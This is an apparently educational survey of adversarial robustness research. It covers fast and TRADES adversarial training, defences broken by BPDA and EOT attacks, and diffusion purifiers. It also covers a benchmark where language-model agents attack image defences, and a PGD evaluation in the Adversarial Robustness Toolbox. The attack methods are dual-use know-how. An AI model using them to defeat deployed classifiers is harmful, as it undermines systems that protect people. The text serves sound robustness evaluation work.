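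Wong and his co-authors used a single-step attack to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in 6 minutes on one graphics card. The original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from a different network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the number of epochs from 205 to between 10 and 15. Seven-step PGD training with the same changes reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The changes therefore sped up training by a factor of about 280, and the single-step attack by a further factor of 2.8.

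They said fast training was as effective as PGD training. It does match the robust accuracy published in 2017, but their longer CIFAR-10 runs show that it is less effective than PGD training with their own improved recipe. The robust accuracies below were measured using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training attack, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
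| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 60.9% with fast training and 64.4% with free training. Exact checks, where possible, also confirm that the robustness is real. For a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, robust accuracy was 97.5% against PGD, and a formal verification method proved 96.8%.

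### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network becomes moderately robust, and then within an epoch or two its accuracy against PGD falls to zero, even on the training images. Its accuracy against FGSM does not reveal this collapse. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a collapse at around epoch 23 of a CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

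They traced the failure to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To test this, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random nearby point, which is 1 when both point the same way. The cosine fell sharply at the moment of collapse, a sign that the loss surface was curved as it had been in the networks of 2016.

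Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps because it makes the final change shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is better over shorter distances. In support of this, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with a random start, when they stopped both runs early. Wong and his co-authors had given a different explanation, that the training examples needed to cover the whole budget, whereas plain FGSM always moves each pixel by exactly ε in one direction or the other. That explanation is probably wrong, because PGD training with every pixel's change forced to +ε or −ε gave 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the in-between values were unnecessary.

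A smaller perturbation only postpones the problem. With the random start, training worked up to ε = 9/255 instead of 6/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. The collapse can also return when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, an extra loss term that rewards aligned gradients, and it prevented the collapse at every budget they tried. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead uses a few batches of PGD training to recover the network whenever the collapse occurs. Many variants have followed, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) criticises earlier fixes for not adequately explaining the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for testing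 whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

This collapse in robust accuracy is much easier to detect than to explain. Wong and his co-authors ran five-step PGD on a single training minibatch at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping early gave the plain FGSM run 38.9% robust accuracy instead of zero, although its clean accuracy at that point was only 71.1%.

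### TRADES and the choice between clean and robust accuracy

Mądry's objective trains only on altered images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the robust error, which is one minus true robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

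The natural error is one minus clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point it labels differently. A model with 95% clean accuracy and 50% true robust accuracy has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 45%.

Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within the budget of D(f(x), f(x′))

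Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and D measures how different two such lists are. The original paper uses 1/λ for β and cross-entropy for D. Later texts, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use β and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical. The second term does not use the correct label, so it penalises changes to correct and incorrect predictions alike. PGD finds x′, starting at a tiny random offset from x because the gradient of D is zero at x.

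Suppose a two-label network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.6 on its worst altered version. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the divergence is 0.23. If the network gave 0.6 on both, the divergence would be zero but the first term would rise to 0.51. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.33 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, so the confident but less stable prediction has the lower loss. Raising β to 6 increases the first total to 1.46 and leaves the second unchanged, so the stable prediction then has the lower loss.

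The same exchange appeared when Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, with a small network and a 20-step attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained means losing more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. If mistakes on attacked and ordinary inputs were equally harmful, β = 5 would be better than β = 1 only if attackers had altered more than 47% of the inputs. A developer would therefore choose a high β mainly when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error.

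Zhang and his co-authors argued that some trade-off is unavoidable, using the example of a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The classifier that labels every point correctly has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same label has 50% for both. But in this example a perturbation within the budget can change the correct label, so the altered inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence of a trade-off in classifying photographs.

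With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 56.6% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry's network. It also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines how the method's measured robustness can be too high.

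### Robust overfitting

Much of that lead over PGD training came from when training stopped. Developers usually train standard networks for as long as is practical, because longer training rarely lowers test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling.

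They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%, when Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end. The published figure of 56.6% came from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. The best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% under the same kind of 20-step attack, slightly above TRADES. A comparison of two training methods without a common stopping rule may mostly measure how long each one ran.

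Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score leaks information from the test set into the model. Rice and co-authors therefore held back 1,000 training images as a validation set, attacked them with PGD during training and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on them. On a smaller network, the selected checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, 0.2 points below the best checkpoint of the run. Attacking the validation images adds about 2% to the computation in each epoch, since the same attack already runs on the other 49,000 images.

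Penalties on large weights and two forms of data augmentation all gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did, and the best of them reached 51.2%. Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier clearly improved robust accuracy, to 59.8%, and that figure also required early stopping. Early stopping on robust validation accuracy became usual practice because it took so little effort and nothing else worked as well on its own.

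The validation images matter because the check for catastrophic overfitting cannot detect robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting lowers accuracy against PGD on the training images too, so one training minibatch is enough to reveal it. In robust overfitting, accuracy against PGD keeps improving on the training images while it declines on new ones, so a developer who monitors only the training data will miss the decline.

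## Defences that failed under stronger attacks, 2018–2026

Developers published many defences in 2017 and 2018, and reported higher robust accuracy for some of them than for adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. They attacked each defence within its own threat model. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their reported accuracy.

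The networks of 2016 had learned to mask their gradients during training. In the seven defences, the masking resulted from the design, for instance because a step had no useful derivative. Athalye and his co-authors called this special case of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" and distinguished three kinds.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and backpropagating through it doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixels. JPEG compression causes the same problem because it also rounds.

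The countermeasure is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that does nearly the same thing. If a preprocessor g returns an image close to its input, the identity function will do, and for a classifier f

gradient of f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ gradient of f at g(x̂)

A pixel at 0.52 is rounded to 0.5 before it reaches the classifier. If the classifier's gradient at 0.5 is positive, BPDA with a budget of 0.04 and a step of 0.02 moves the pixel to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, and then to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the classifier's input. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth substitute for rounding on the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack far weaker or completely ineffective, because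 it then targeted a different model.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 became 1111110000). Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA cut that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The developers had trained the network against a weaker attack of their own, so its training included no examples as damaging as those BPDA produced.

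Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random. One enlarged a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and padded it at a random position, which allows 12,528 combinations. A change that works for one combination may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the average gradient over n random draws tᵢ:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The defence's developers had dismissed an attack over many combinations as computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of those combinations at each step, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when Athalye and his co-authors counted an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. EOT needed only ten samples per step to defeat another defence, which switched off random units inside the network.

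Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the loop's steps, so a hundred factors of 0.8 give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a hundred factors of 1.2 give about 8 × 10⁷. To avoid the loop, the attacker reparameterises the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searches over z using the gradient of the classifier's output, f(h(z)).

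Defense-GAN searched for the output of an image generator that lay closest to the input and classified that output instead. Athalye and his co-authors found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would have returned these unchanged, but the actual search altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so they counted the defence as only partly broken.

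| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset and norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet, L2 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L∞ | 0% |
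| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L∞, half the budget | 15% |

### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training changes a differentiable network's parameters but adds no rounding, randomness or loop, so an attacker can still compute a usable gradient. The attacks succeeded against Mądry's network on many images, but no more often than its developers had said they would. The developers had already run every test for gradient masking that Athalye and his co-authors recommend. Because the network was trained against PGD, it could not lower its training loss just by misdirecting a weak attack.

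A defence survived re-examination if its claimed accuracy was correct, even if that accuracy was low. Cascade adversarial training, which takes some of its training examples from an earlier network, also survived, with about 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for Mądry's network. The cascade figure was accurate because its developers had tested against the Carlini–Wagner attack and published the poor result.

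### Checks a tester can run

Athalye and colleagues listed signs of masked gradients, most of which compare two attacks whose ranking the tester knows in advance.

- Run FGSM and PGD at the same budget. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much, and if it doesn't, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum.
- Run a black-box attack beside the white-box one. A white-box attacker can ignore the extra information, so should never do worse. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper: transferred examples cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
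- Raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole image. Attack success should reach 100%. If it stops short, the attack is failing on images where success is certainly possible. Success should also never fall as the budget grows.
- Try 100,000 or more random changes on images that the gradient attack could not defeat. Since random changes are so much weaker than worst-case ones, they should find nothing.

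A failed check shows that the attack is faulty. Passing them all does not show that it is sound, and some masked models pass.

Evaluations still check defences with longer attacks and larger perturbations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that read web pages as images, extended its attack to 180 steps to see whether it had converged. One defence lost another 2.5 points of accuracy. A second lost 15, so the shorter attack had clearly overstated its robustness. At a perturbation budget of 128/255, large enough to turn a page uniform grey, the two defences still scored 30% and 35%. Those last two figures are hard to interpret because the test used only ten pages and some decisions were correct by luck.

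Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist in their 2019 guide. They ask testers to state a precise threat model, report clean accuracy, use adaptive attacks, and avoid relying on FGSM or on the attack used in training. They also ask testers to plot attack success against the perturbation budget, try several kinds of attack, and confirm that the adaptive attack beats the generic ones. They warn that the items are neither necessary nor sufficient, since some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of them and Mądry's defence, among the strongest known at the time, did not.

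A checklist can easily become a formality. For example, the appendix to a later version of the defence paper *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers each checklist item in a line or two. It lists three attacks as adaptive, but two of them, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, were not designed for that defence.

### Thirteen defences and one worked case

Almost no new defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen of these defences from leading conferences. Using only well-known techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its developers had claimed. The developers of twelve acknowledged the attacks, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

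One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask its gradients. In each layer, it kept the k largest outputs and set the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1 and a layer's two outputs are 3.00 and 2.99. The defence passes on (3.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output by 0.02, the defence passes on (0, 3.01) instead. Both values have changed by about 3, yet the gradient with respect to the second output was zero at the original image, as if that output had no influence.

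The developers reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a network without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. Their gradient attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They also tested the defence with transfer attacks, which they called the strongest black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because a transfer attack's success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. They can therefore rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

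Tramèr and his co-authors first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction from an image. Within a change of 0.1% of the input range, the scores repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped, so the gradient at any one point did not show how they would change over a larger distance.

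Comparing the loss at many points around an image can reveal which direction increases it, even when the gradients are masked. The attack therefore estimated the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, and followed that slope for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it, which is worse than adversarial training achieves on an ordinary network. The attack used during training could not find damaging examples through the masked gradients, so the network never learned to resist them.

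Another of the thirteen defences shows why copying an earlier adaptive attack is not enough. It detected adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores shifted more than they would for a natural image. Its developers had tested it against PGD combined with EOT and still reported a 71.4% detection rate. But PGD pushes the wrong label's score abnormally high, which made the examples detectable. Tramèr and his co-authors instead picked a natural image from another class and searched for a perturbation that would reproduce that image's logits. With EOT applied to this objective, the attack always fooled the classifier and was never detected.

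They concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Diffusion purification

A third defence among the thirteen had such random scores that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier made a mistake. The same weakness reappeared in diffusion purification, a popular type of defence in the 2020s.

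A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. A purifier such as DiffPure adds enough random noise to the input to mask a small adversarial change, then uses the diffusion model to recover a clean image for the classifier. Because this process is random and takes many steps, an attacker's gradients are both stochastic and unstable. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that short purification runs were vulnerable, partly because gradients through them are easier to compute, while long runs lowered accuracy on clean images. This was an early hint that some of the apparent robustness came from the difficulty of computing gradients.

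The simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function, is also poorly suited to diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifiers on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression return nearly the same image, so the approximation works reasonably well for them. It is much less accurate for diffusion purifiers because they make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

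Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, traced many high robustness scores for purifiers to faulty gradient code. Computing an exact gradient through all the steps at once takes too much memory, so programs store the intermediate images and recompute each step during the backward pass. Some earlier programs recomputed steps at slightly different diffusion times because of rounding, and others averaged too few random draws. The *DiffHammer* attack, which Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) designed specifically for purifiers, left DiffPure with 22.7% robust accuracy in their implementation and 10.2% with the corrected gradients.

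MimicDiffusion was the most extreme case. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original tests therefore lacked a meaningful gradient, and measured robust accuracy was 92.67%. Restoring the missing derivatives and using a stricter scoring rule reduced it to 2.73%.

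The scoring rule makes a large difference for any random defence. Earlier tests usually purified the final adversarial image once and checked whether the classifier labelled it correctly. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this underestimates an attacker who can resubmit an image, and counted the attack as successful if any of several purifications caused an error. If each purification has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten is 65%. The chance of six or more failures is about 0.015%, so a defender who purifies ten times and takes the majority label gets much better protection, but uses ten times the computation.

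Kassis and colleagues measured both on 256 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Another purifier in the table, GDMP, uses the input as a guide.

| Attack | DiffPure, correct in all ten | DiffPure, majority of ten | GDMP, correct in all ten | GDMP, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Exact gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

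Testing DiffPure under majority voting with BPDA alone would have overestimated its accuracy by 33 points. Kassis and colleagues also argue that attacks tailored to purifiers are unnecessary once the gradients are correct, but their evidence is mixed. With identical gradient code, the tailored attack by Wang and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy more than the plain attack did under the stricter rule (to 10.2% rather than 17.2%), but it was less effective against GDMP under majority voting (25.4% rather than 16.8%).

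Majority voting still gave some protection against norm-bounded attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes that protection mainly to randomness, which hides effective attack directions, and reports that the purifiers could remove little of the adversarial perturbation.

Kassis and his co-authors then defeated the vote with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which survive the added noise better. No purifier they tested kept more than 3.13% accuracy. The attack shows that the purifiers are unsafe against a realistic attacker, but it limits a measure of visible difference instead of a norm, so it falls outside the threat model under which their developers had claimed robustness. The table is therefore the fairer test of the original claims. *TARO* (2026) presents a newer purifier that held up substantially better against the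 smooth attack in its developers' own tests, where an older one again fell to 0.0%.

Weak tests are likely to continue because strong attacks take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier that used only nine diffusion steps and managed about 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used BPDA with EOT because exact gradients were too demanding to compute. On images, BPDA is weaker than attacks that use exact gradients, so the paper's adaptive results may well be too optimistic, though nobody has shown that the gap is as large for audio. An attacker with more time or hardware would not face the tester's limit. Athalye and his co-authors argued in 2018 that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

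### Gradient masking in TRADES

Adversarial training can also mask gradients without any added component. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* found that some runs of TRADES, the method with an adjustable weight β on stability, scored far higher against PGD on validation images than against AutoAttack, a stronger standard suite of attacks, on test images. Whether masking occurs can vary by chance between runs of the same training recipe. Small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and more classes all made masking more likely.

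A developer would choose a low β to protect clean accuracy. Early stopping could make the problem worse, because it would favour a checkpoint whose masked gradients raised its score against PGD. Developers therefore need to run a stronger attack on each finished network, even when the method has a good record.

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) gives an earlier warning. It measures how far an attack stopped from a point where no small allowed step would raise the loss. A high value means PGD has not converged. The TRADES study recommends adding Gaussian noise to the training images when FOSC passes a threshold, and found that some unstable runs recovered. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, runs a FOSC check before attacks that need more compute and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. That figure does not measure how many masked models the check misses.

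### Can language models break defences?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years on a large research archive and selected 211 varied image defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, often because it needed outdated libraries. The remaining 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. Another 24 came from a Google self-study course that rewrote published defences as short, readable exercises.

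For each defence, a language-model agent receives the code, a working way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the clean accuracy. The score doesn't depend on the attack method or on how convincingly the agent describes it.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The benchmark's developers then built an agent that worked in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, got this far on the 51 real implementations:

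| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and read its output | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with FGSM | 13 |
| Break the defence with an iterative attack | 11 |

Twenty defences stopped the agent before it had computed a gradient, usually because they altered the image with complicated ordinary code. In one later failure, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which resembles BPDA but gives no useful direction. When obfuscated gradients led an iterative attack in the wrong direction, the agent never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that the old library lacks.

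Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 exercises (75%) but only 6 of 51 real implementations (12%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more real implementations (11). Since the exercises implement ideas from the same literature, much of the gap between exercises and real code probably comes from the difficulty of reading and repairing untidy research code. Some of the real defences also had published breaks, but giving the model the relevant attack paper did not significantly help it.

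The later, published version of *AutoAdvExBench* supersedes the first scores, with Claude Opus 4 breaking 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and an ensemble of agents breaking 87% and 37%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are at most a lower bound on what agents could do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents allowed to revise attack code repeatedly produced white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, partly through better tuning. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated fairly described practice in 2020, but it now has exceptions.

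## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 2018–2026

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. IBM Research released it in April 2018, when CleverHans and Foolbox already supplied attacks on image networks. In a post later that year, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, IBM Research said ART differed in focusing on defences and on letting engineers combine several of them in one system.

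Some of those defences did not work. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists JPEG compression, thermometer encoding and PixelDefend among the library's defences, but attacks by Athalye and colleagues had already cut accuracy under all three to between 0% and 9%. A defence's inclusion in ART therefore shows only that it has been implemented.

### From image networks to four threats

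Version 0.3.0 was mainly for image recognition. It added PGD and a defence against backdoors, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. A backdoored road-sign classifier might classify ordinary stop signs correctly but label any stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit sign. ART's defence groups the training samples by the activity they cause inside the network, since poisoned samples tend to form a separate group.

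In 2019, version 1.0 extended ART to tabular data and to conventional models such as decision trees, which many businesses use. Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees. If a tree's output is "refuse the loan" for any income below 30,000, the output is the same at 25,000 and 25,001, so the gradient is zero. Version 1.0 therefore included an attack written for decision trees, several black-box attacks, and a method for verifying the robustness of tree ensembles.

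IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation in the summer of 2020. Version 1.4, released later that year, was the first to cover all four threats that IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (learning about its training data). It also added support for object detection and speech recognition. IBM demonstrated the inference tools by attacking a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to try to tell whether a given person's record had been in the training data. Anonymising the data or training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, made the attack less successful with little loss of accuracy.

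Recent releases have changed less. Version 1.19.0 added two evasion attacks and a detector. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 added support for newer YOLO object detectors and dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for those frameworks. Anyone repeating an old test on either framework needs an older version of ART.

In June 2026, the newest release was still 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page for *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The page listed 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including those by automated build systems. Other versions made up 37% of downloads over the preceding quarter, so a test report that names only "ART" omits the version number, which readers need.

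### Estimators, attacks and defences

ART separates the model from the attack. The user puts the model inside a wrapper, which version 1.0 called a classifier and later versions call an estimator. Every attack calls this wrapper. Version 1.0 had 18 evasion attacks and wrappers for ten frameworks. Writing each attack separately for each framework would have taken up to 180 implementations.

What an attack can do depends on what the wrapper provides:

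- All classifier wrappers have a `predict` method, which returns the model's outputs. Black-box attacks need nothing else, so ART can also wrap a plain Python function.
- Wrappers for models with gradients add `loss_gradient` and `class_gradient`. FGSM and PGD follow the first.
- Neural-network wrappers also return the activations of a chosen layer, and can switch the network between training and prediction.

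Defences attach to the same wrapper. The user can give it a list of preprocessing steps, which it applies in order to each input before passing it to the model. Other wrappers go around the first one, including one that implements expectation over transformation (EOT) for models that behave randomly.

### An evasion test in code

The following test runs PGD against a PyTorch classifier for CIFAR-10. `x_test` holds the test images as a 32-bit floating-point array with values from 0 to 1, and `y_test` holds the correct labels as integers. `mean` and `std` are the averages and standard deviations that the developer used to normalise the training images.

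```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent

model.eval()
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(mean, std),
)

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
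    classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
    max_iter=100, num_random_init=5,
)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)

clean_ok = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
adv_ok = classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
print("clean accuracy", clean_ok.mean())
print("robust accuracy", (clean_ok & adv_ok).mean())
print("largest change", np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max())
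```

The import paths match later 1.x releases; in version 1.0, the wrappers were in `art.classifiers`. The attack takes 100 steps from each of five random starting points. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels both the original and the attacked version correctly, because the original also lies within the perturbation budget. The last line should print about 0.031, which is 8/255. A larger number means the attack exceeded the perturbation limit, and zero means it did not change the images.

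### Settings that weaken a test

Several mistakes in this code would raise robust accuracy without causing an error message.

**Input range.** If pixels run from 0 to 255 and `eps` stays at 8/255, the attack can change each pixel by only about 0.03 of a brightness step. This limit is 255 times too small, so robust accuracy will be close to clean accuracy.

**Normalisation.** The default setting for `preprocessing` is (0, 1), which leaves the images unchanged. A tester who forgets to normalise will probably notice, because clean accuracy drops. Normalising the images before passing them to the wrapper is a mistake that is harder to notice, because clean accuracy is correct but `eps` now applies to the normalised values. With a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly right for CIFAR-10, a normalised change of 8/255 is a change of only 2/255 in the original pixels.

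PyTorch networks behave differently in training mode and prediction mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. An attack run in this mode follows the gradients of a function that keeps changing and differs from the deployed model. Calling `model.eval()` switches the network to prediction mode.

An attack with too few steps can stop while it is still making progress. One defence that combined several networks had 48% robust accuracy against 10 steps of PGD and 0% against 100 steps.

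A tester may leave out a preprocessing step such as JPEG compression because it has no useful gradient. The resulting adversarial examples may then fail against the deployed system, which does apply that step.

### Attacks that fail unnoticed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reported the figures for the 10-step test in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. To detect such mistakes automatically, they identified six ways a gradient attack fails and wrote a check for each.

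| What goes wrong | How the check detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss at 100 points very close to the image differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average | Average over many points |
| Discarded success | The final point fools nothing, but an earlier one did | Return the best point |
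| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total fall in the attack's loss came in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The example fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

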